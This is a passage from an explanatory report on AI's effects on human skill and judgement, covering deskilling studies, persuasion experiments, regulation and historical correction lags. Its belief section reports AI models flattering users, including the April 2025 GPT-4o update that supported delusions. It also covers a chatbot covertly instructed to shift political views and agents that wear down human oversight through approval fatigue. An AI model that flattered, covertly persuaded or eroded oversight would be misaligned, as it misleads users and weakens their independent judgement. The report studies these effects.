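| Pedersen and colleagues | Both | For months after the AI was gone |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Deskilling | One informal exercise during the year |

The best example of deskilling over a long period involves older software that didn't use AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

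Few trials have tested people long after they used AI. In one that did, by André Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less than their classmates in a surprise test 45 days later. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence of a lasting effect. No researcher in these studies measured a loss and then retested people after giving them time to practise, so it is unknown how easily a lost skill returns.

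Whether people notice seems to depend on the situation. The Turkish pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. The programmers judged their learning more accurately, since those with AI rated it lower than those without. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) also said that learning with AI tends to be shallower. Several of the cancer specialists noticed a change in themselves, but only after months.

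A doctor who began finding adenomas in 22 patients out of 100 instead of 28 might not notice from day to day, because the change shows up only in averages. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the Polish study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise.

### How strong the evidence is

These studies meet the definition of a credible warning. For learning with AI chatbots, a reasonable date for the warning is 15 July 2024, when Bastani and colleagues completed their working paper. For deskilling among doctors, the first substantial data came in August 2025, although reviewers had already suggested the danger on theoretical grounds.

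The evidence is now close to strong for one narrow claim, that people who let AI give them the answers while they practise tend to do worse on their own immediately afterwards. Independent teams have found this in school mathematics, programming and reading. Teachers would expect the same of pupils who copy from a friend.

There is no strong evidence yet that the effect grows with years of use, that experienced people generally lose their skills, or that AI weakens judgement as a whole. Of the skills these trials measured, reading comprehension is the closest to judgement. No trial tested whether people became worse at weighing conflicting evidence or spotting a bad argument on their own.

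Research is also scarce. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The review looked only for harm, so it cannot show how common harm is. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling, though they may have missed some that used other words for it. Most of the relevant studies come from medicine, education and psychology.

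A better trial would test people before they start using AI, follow them for at least a year beside a similar group without it, and test both groups regularly with the AI off. It would need to be fairly large. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

The improved fractions experiment found a difference of 0.2, which would take about 400 people per group to detect reliably if nobody in the group without AI used it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. If the same happened in a long trial, the measured difference would shrink to about 0.13 (0.2 × 0.65), and researchers would need about 950 people per group. Robert Kehoe's control groups were contaminated with lead, which hid its harm in much the same way.

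## AI and belief: persuasion, flattery, deference and sameness

AI can change what people believe without weakening their skills. It can persuade them of a new view, or flatter them by confirming a view they already hold, which researchers call sycophancy. People can also defer to AI, accepting its answers without checking them. If many people consult the same few systems, their writing and ideas may become more alike.

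### One persuasive conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

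The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
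| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their views more when a persuader made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

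In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

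### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether slow, hidden influence is more powerful than open argument. It could be, because people don't resist what they haven't noticed and small effects can add up. The 3,160 American voters in the study first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks, so that they would get to know and trust it.

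For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
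|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect. The 1-point shift could have been due to chance, although the broader measure of attitude showed a slight effect.

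Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the argument. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did see it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

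The influence was partly visible to users. Those who used the persuasive version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them.

The comparison does flatter the open conversation in one way, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If it faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's experiments, it would eventually fall to:

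0.36 × (1.9 ÷ 12.9) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

That is not much more than the hidden argument achieved. But the hidden argument's effect probably fades too, since it seemed larger among people who had discussed a relevant subject within a day of the final survey.

Small doses of lead did so much damage because lead accumulates in the body. The shifts in opinion about basic income did not accumulate, so covert persuasion on a single issue does not look like a cumulative harm. The experiment is weaker evidence against other kinds of slow influence. It lasted only eight weeks, and its instructions were deliberately restrained. In a separate test, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore have a lasting effect on opinions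 about subjects that people raise themselves.

### Flattery and quarrels

AI models can flatter users on any subject. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people, and found that the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

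In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggested that these effects may have arisen because the flattering AI said less about the other person's point of view.

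This shows that a flattering AI gives worse advice than a critical one, but not that people would have been better off without AI, because everyone in the experiment used one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI. Each of its 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share, and said which way they were leaning before each one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet its advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed predicted it would push them further apart. An AI instructed to flatter more had a weaker effect, but it did not push people apart either.

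This is probably because a biased adviser still passes on useful facts and some objections, and people allow for the bias. Where a decision had a right answer, the AI made people somewhat more accurate. The findings of the two studies can both be true, because someone deciding how to invest has less pride at stake than someone describing a quarrel, and the AI is given only one side of a quarrel.

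Allowing for bias is harder when the flattery consists of well-chosen examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers, and those who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds. Suppose that someone guesses the rule is "even numbers", when in fact any whole number is allowed. If examples arrived at random, an even number would be twice as likely under the guess as under the true rule, so each one should double the odds that the guess is right. Five in a row would multiply the odds by:

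2⁵ = 32

But if the AI gives only even numbers because the user mentioned them, the examples are no evidence. A user who doesn't realise this will become far too confident, even though every example is correct and the user's reasoning is sound.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI once corrected a case of flattery within days. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions.

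OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update came to flatter users. During training, the company scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

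OpenAI's update did well on the usual tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update anyway. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted five days in total.

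Several things made this correction easy. The change was sudden, so users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used a week earlier. Its worst replies were absurd enough to share, and the press took an interest. One company controlled the product and had an older version ready, so it could fix the problem without a new law or invention. The update resembled the cluster of rare liver cancers among vinyl chloride workers, where the harm was also striking and had one obvious source.

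But OpenAI had only gone back to an earlier version, and milder flattery remained common. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, with two sets of instructions:

| | No special instructions | Instructions to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view | 72% | 55% |
| Correct answers when a user kept pushing a wrong one | 60% | 82% |

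People found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Two hundred people each discussed policy with one of four versions of the model. Which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Models may also flatter users more when those users are vulnerable. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) reports that seven models judged the same behaviour more harshly when it was a stranger's than when it was the user's own. The gap widened when the user seemed lonely or distressed.

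Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in December 2022 that language models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. If that was the first credible warning, ordinary flattery has already gone uncorrected for about four years, whereas the bad update was corrected in five days. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in flattery. They also found that people enjoyed the extra-flattering version less, so companies may already be supplying about as much flattery as users want, which would give them little reason to increase or reduce it.

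### When to trust an AI's answer

Accepting an answer without checking it is often sensible. Hardly anyone checks a doctor's reasoning, and an AI that is right more often than its user seems to deserve at least as much trust. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers two ways of trusting such an AI. Under preemptionism, the AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, the user treats the verdict as a strong reason and weighs it alongside the others.

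The argument for preemptionism is that if an AI is usually right when it and a user disagree, a user who sometimes overrules it will make more mistakes than one who always defers. Lange objects that even a very good AI can miss something the user knows, and that its success makes this easy to forget. An AI may also give no reasons that the user can understand, so a user who drops their own reasons is left with none.

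A simple example shows what each side gets right. Suppose that an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, that its user would answer 70% correctly alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they would typically get:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

The user and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them, so a user who has to choose between the two answers does best by always choosing the AI's. But those 34 questions also include seven of the AI's ten mistakes, so users who check only the answers that differ from their own could catch most of its mistakes with about a third of the work of checking every answer. This works only if they form their own view first, and it stops working if their own judgement gets much worse.

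Lange prefers the total evidence view. He would have people defer to a reliable AI unless:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors;
- an equally reliable source disagrees; or
- the user knows something that the AI probably didn't consider.

He argues that this would keep people's expertise from wasting away, but he offers no data on whether it would.

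People may not notice when one of these conditions applies. In Hackenburg's experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. This is indirect evidence about deference, because people in a short online chat had little reason to look anything up, but it suggests that they cannot rely on their own sense of whether an answer is false.

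Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a search engine gives people several documents and leaves them to judge which to believe, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer. They coined the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces judgement, so that people feel they know something without having assessed it. They base their argument on how language models work and did not measure how common epistemia is among users.

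### Individual gain and collective loss

AI can help each person in a group while leaving the group worse off. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors. Some worked without AI and some received metaphors from it. Others thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The researchers then measured how similar each metaphor was to the rest of its group, with higher numbers meaning more alike:

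| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Independent judges rated people's work as more creative when the AI had supplied the idea, so each writer had a reason to accept its suggestions. But the group's ideas became more alike, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had brought largely disappeared. When people thought of their own metaphors, the ideas stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more uniform. When AI models played the part of each writer, even the best model's metaphors at first had only about three-quarters of the diversity of those by people working without AI. The metaphors became more varied when the models wrote in the writers' native languages or chose words more randomly, but no model matched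 the people's variety while still writing fluently.

Larger collections of writing show a similar pattern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites Sourati and colleagues, who analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the main content of a text but made its style simpler and more like that of other texts.

Sameness could do more damage to beliefs than to metaphors. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time because individual mistakes cancel out. If everyone instead copies an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real voters already share many of their mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller, and none of these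 experiments measured it.

Some convergence is good. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, AI brought people's choices closer together and, on questions with a right answer, made them more accurate. Less variety does no harm if the answers lost were wrong, so a study of sameness needs to check whether people are converging on the truth.

Other claims about groups are still only arguments. One theory, which Denton and colleagues present as speculation, is that people add to shared knowledge as a by-product of learning, for example by working something out and explaining it to others. If they get answers from AI instead, they may learn and contribute less, and eventually the AI would have less good material to learn from. Denton and colleagues also caution that families and communities will ask chatbots about past events rather than reconstructing them together, which could change what they remember.

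## How governments, developers and institutions have responded to AI's effects on judgement

No binding rule in force in the European Union, China or the United States appears to mainly target AI's effects on skill or reasoning. Lawmakers have moved faster on related problems, such as companion chatbots used by children and chatbots that respond badly to talk of suicide. Conferences and schools can change their own rules without new legislation, and some have done so within months.

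In December 2026, the five dates for the two best-studied effects are:

| | Learning with chatbots | Doctors' skill at colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of exposure | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | About 2021 |
| First credible warning | July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Strong evidence | Nearly, for one narrow claim | Not yet |
| First binding rule | None | None in force |
| Effective correction | None | None |

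The correction lag for learning is nearly two and a half years so far. For doctors, it is about 16 months counting from the first data, or about seven years counting from a 2019 guideline by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which named deskilling and over-reliance as possible risks of AI.

### Official reports

In February 2026, a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence for use by governments. One section covers human autonomy, roughly the ability to set and act on goals that reflect one's own values. It cites early evidence that handing mental work to AI may weaken skills that autonomy partly depends on, such as critical thinking.

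The report uses the Polish colonoscopy study as its main example but understates the fall in detection. It gives the fall as 6%, when it was 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. It also treats the fall as a loss of ability, which the study could not establish.

The evidence on over-reliance is better. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked with an AI's suggestions on a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

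Researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots, and few have followed users for long, so they cannot yet tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The report calls the possible effects on society as a whole "highly speculative" and says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

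Other official and expert reports have raised the subject, though none of them obliges anyone to act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists over-reliance as a risk, which one expert described as a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment". The *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations by the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, covers individual autonomy in the same section as child safety.

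### The European AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows what changed in the three provisions closest to human judgement:

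| Subject | Main requirement | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (Article 5) | Nobody may supply or use AI that harmfully distorts people's decisions through hidden or deliberately deceptive techniques | None |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI | Replaced a stricter duty |
| Over-reliance (Article 14) | Suppliers must enable people who oversee high-risk AI to stay aware that they may trust it too readily | Postponed |

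The manipulation rule has applied since February 2025, but only when four conditions are met:

- the technique is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive;
- it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that gives a pupil the answers to her homework doesn't meet the first condition, because it openly does what she asked. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income might meet it, but it barely changed people's views, which would be hard to call significant harm.

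Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that the ban would not cover addictive chatbots because their developers do not intend to cause addiction. This reading may be too narrow, since the ban also covers techniques that distort behaviour without aiming to. Even on a broader reading, though, the ban concerns the decisions people make and does not address the gradual loss of their abilities.

The literacy rule originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They now have to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter duty lasted less than 18 months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that it did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

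Neither version protects existing skills. The Act defines AI literacy as knowing enough to use AI in an informed way and being aware of its risks. An accountant could know all of this and still forget how to do the accounts without AI. The rule covers staff but not pupils or ordinary users.

The over-reliance rule comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers high-risk AI, which includes systems used for purposes such as hiring and many that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A related article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. A regulator might interpret this as a duty to maintain overseers' skills, but the Act does not require anyone to test whether overseers could still do the work without the AI.

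These rules were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring. Lawmakers postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. An AI system for colonoscopy would probably fall under the 2028 date, and even then the rules might not cover one that a hospital bought today.

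Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that laws like this rely on overseers whose skills the technology weakens, much as Bainbridge described in 1983. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, keep asking users to approve their actions. People get tired of this and stop reading what they approve. If developers use those approvals to train new models, the overseers' mistakes could affect those models too.

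Part of this argument rests on the Polish colonoscopy study and the study of essay writers' brain activity, which are weak evidence of lasting skill loss. But oversight can fail without any loss of skill, because an agent can produce more text than an expert has time to check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, adding pauses at important decisions and giving people ways to keep practising the underlying work. The AI Act does not specifically require any of these.

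### Children, companions and self-harm

China and some American states have made rules about chatbots that act like friends or partners. China's internet regulator issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI in 2026. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that the measures include mental health risk assessments, time limits and reminders of reality, though the exact scope is unclear. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering children emotional companionship.

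Chalkidis and Søgaard treat China's legislation as the only exception to governments' neglect of deskilling and AI addiction, but the provisions they list are about mental health and dependence rather than deskilling. A time limit might preserve some skills as a side effect, but probably not if it covers AI companions and leaves out the tools people use for work and homework.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires companies to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Neither law deals with whether users can still write or reason without help.

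The lawsuits have a similar focus. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

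The allegation about delusions is the closest of these to a claim about judgement. But a delusion is a striking event in one person's life, and lawyers can look for its cause in their conversations. A student whose essays are slightly weaker than they would otherwise have been has no comparable evidence to show a court.

### Developers' research and study modes

AI developers and researchers have also concentrated on more visible harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The documents covered subjects such as hate speech, weapons and cyberattacks far more than users' mental health and skills. Their search of conference papers, including about 18,000 from 2025, found none on deskilling. More than 2,000 of the 2025 papers were about AI safety, but only ten were about effects on thinking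 or mental health.

The search used only three terms for deskilling: "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". It would have missed a conference paper like Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, whose title contains none of them, unless the abstract used one. The researchers checked matches in the companies' documents by hand but could not do this for thousands of papers. They also had no access to companies' unpublished work. The count of zero may be wrong, but a few missed papers would not change the overall finding.

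Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, based largely on their own impressions. One is that testers can spot an insult in a single reply, but might have to follow a user through many conversations to detect a loss of skill. Another is that companies earn less if people use their products less.

Developers have since published some relevant work. In January 2026, Anthropic released Shen and Tamkin's experiment and published guidelines under which Claude should not encourage unhealthy dependence. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations in which Claude may have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

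The main product change is the study mode, in which a chatbot asks questions and gives hints instead of immediately giving the answer. Anthropic introduced one for universities in April 2025, OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that July, and Google followed in August. OpenAI's arrived about a year after Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT Tutor, which also gave hints, avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot.

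Study modes are therefore a sensible response to the evidence, but students can switch them off. Students who mainly want answers, like most of the AI users in the larger of Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, have the most to gain from a study mode but are the most likely to avoid it. A school could require a study mode on its own computers but not on pupils' phones.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest going further, with time limits that users cannot override and chatbots that encourage people to think. They showed that a short instruction made DeepSeek's model ask more questions in three sample conversations, but did not test whether anyone learned more.

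### Conferences, schools and doctors

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules within a year. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as papers that make progress on important questions but that their authors may not understand. Such authors could not answer questions after a talk, which would defeat one purpose of a conference. The 99-member programme committee debated the options intensely and voted for a set of experiments for the 2027 meeting.

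STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to write the paper if they disclose it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* add that an author must be visible and give the talk in person. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If authors send no video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

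The video tests whether people understand a result, not whether they could have found it without AI. That seems reasonable for a conference, because an author may learn a great deal from an AI-written proof. But the test isn't strict, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script and nobody asks questions during the recording.

STOC also limited each author to five papers, partly to control the number of submissions. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, but received 1,665. There might have been more without the limit.

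Institutions that act quickly may later relax their rules. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now include it if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work.

New York City's public schools changed direction even sooner. They blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and announced that May that they would lift the restriction. In May 2025, China's education ministry issued guidance that primary pupils should not use AI to generate open-ended content on their own. This guidance comes closer to regulating reasoning than any of the companion laws do, but it leaves much of the enforcement to schools and parents.

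An early warning does not guarantee early monitoring. In medicine, the 2019 endoscopy guideline warned of deskilling before the Polish clinics had AI, but the first substantial data on it appeared six years after the guideline.

### Who measures unaided skill

Several organisations already test what people can do without AI, though not to study its effects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science, and the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The latest round of the adult survey covered 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long, so it is a useful baseline.

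Large surveys can detect small changes. By the rule of thumb used earlier for trials, testing 5,000 people in each round would usually reveal a difference of about:

√(16 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

That is less than one point on an IQ scale, although real surveys are somewhat less precise because of how they choose their samples. The first two rounds of the adult survey were also about 11 years apart.

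Finding the cause of a fall would be harder than detecting it. Adults' literacy had already declined in many countries before chatbots could have had much effect. To separate AI's influence from that trend, researchers would need to ask the same people about their AI use and test them repeatedly, but the surveys test different people in each round. They also leave out most professional skills and the ability to notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

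Hospitals could measure one professional skill fairly easily, because many already record how often each doctor finds adenomas. They would have to note whether the AI was on and regularly switch it off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need roughly this many colonoscopies without AI in each period:

16 × 0.254 × 0.746 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 840

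(0.254 is the average of the two detection rates, and 0.746 is the remainder.) One doctor might take years to do that many, but a group of 20 would need only 42 each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a similar idea for workplaces in general, where employers would check for over-reliance on AI by periodically testing staff or running "reliance drills". These are only proposals so far, and no public programme appears to test the same workers regularly with their AI switched off.

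## How long correction takes: estimates from past cases

Five well-documented harms (asbestos, leaded petrol, tobacco, vinyl chloride and CFCs) took a median of 51 years to correct after the first credible warning. Correction was much faster for dangerous medicines, with a median of six years between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal from sale. Both figures depend heavily on which dates count as the start and the end, and asbestos is the clearest example.

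### Asbestos: three years or a hundred

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In Britain the lag was 100 years, from the factory inspector Lucy Deane's report in 1898 to the decision to ban white asbestos in 1998.

Other warnings soon followed Deane's. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes a 33-year-old worker with diseased lungs who saw a London doctor, Montague Murray, in 1899. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

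Bartrip (1998) argues in *Too little, too late?* that these warnings look clear only in hindsight. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades in the inspectors' 1898 report, and it took up less than six lines of the next year's 536-page report. The British industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921. As late as 1929, a chest specialist could find no mention of asbestos in the standard works on lung disease. Bartrip says knowledge advanced quickly only after 1924, when the pathologist William Cooke described the death of Nellie Kershaw, a worker from Rochdale.

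Factory inspectors began an inquiry in March 1928, after a case of asbestosis, a lung-scarring disease, in a Glasgow hospital. Edward Merewether examined 363 workers and found the disease in about a quarter of them, including 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Binding rules followed in 1931, only three years after the inquiry began.

Deane's report still counts as a credible warning, because she was a competent observer and cited both medical cases and a microscopic examination of the dust. But Bartrip is right that a reader in 1898 could not have known that her warning would matter more than the others in the same volume.

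The end date is just as uncertain. The 1931 rules covered only part of the manufacturing process and left out people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. They led to two prosecutions in 37 years. In 1969 the government set a limit on dust, but the cancer researcher Julian Peto later estimated that one in ten workers would still get asbestosis at that limit.

European imports stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and fell to 100,000 tonnes in 1993. A fall of 37%, the standard used above for lead and tobacco, would bring them to 504,000 tonnes. If the decline was steady, that took:

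(800,000 − 504,000) ÷ (700,000 ÷ 13) ≈ 5.5 years

Effective correction therefore came in about 1985, although plenty of asbestos remained in buildings. The possible lags, in years, are:

| Clock starts | First rules, 1931 | Dust limit, 1969 | Large fall in use, about 1985 | Decision to ban, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| Cooke's paper, 1924 | 7 | 45 | 61 | 74 |
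| Official inquiry, 1928 | 3 | 41 | 57 | 70 |

The lag also differs between the diseases that asbestos causes. *Protecting the workers* gives the year researchers linked each disease to asbestos and the year Britain officially recognised it as an industrial disease. The gap was seven years for asbestosis (1924 to 1931) and six for mesothelioma (1960 to 1966), but 30 for lung cancer (1955 to 1985). As with vinyl chloride, a rare disease was much easier to blame on its cause than a common one. Mesothelioma is very rare without asbestos, whereas smoking was causing a great many lung cancers at the time. Germany had accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer while the disease was still fairly uncommon, and began compensating asbestos workers for it in 1943.

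A court may overturn a binding rule. According to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, the US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a rule on asbestos, but an appeal court overturned its most important parts.

Gee and Greenberg also cite a Dutch study, written for Greenpeace, of the harm caused by the delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965, when specialists already accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, so each year of delay added roughly 1,200 victims on average.

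### Seven cases side by side

The table below counts from the first credible warning of any serious harm, which means 1898 for asbestos and 1949 for vinyl chloride.

| Case | Start of exposure | First credible warning | Strong evidence | First binding rule | Effective correction | Correction lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
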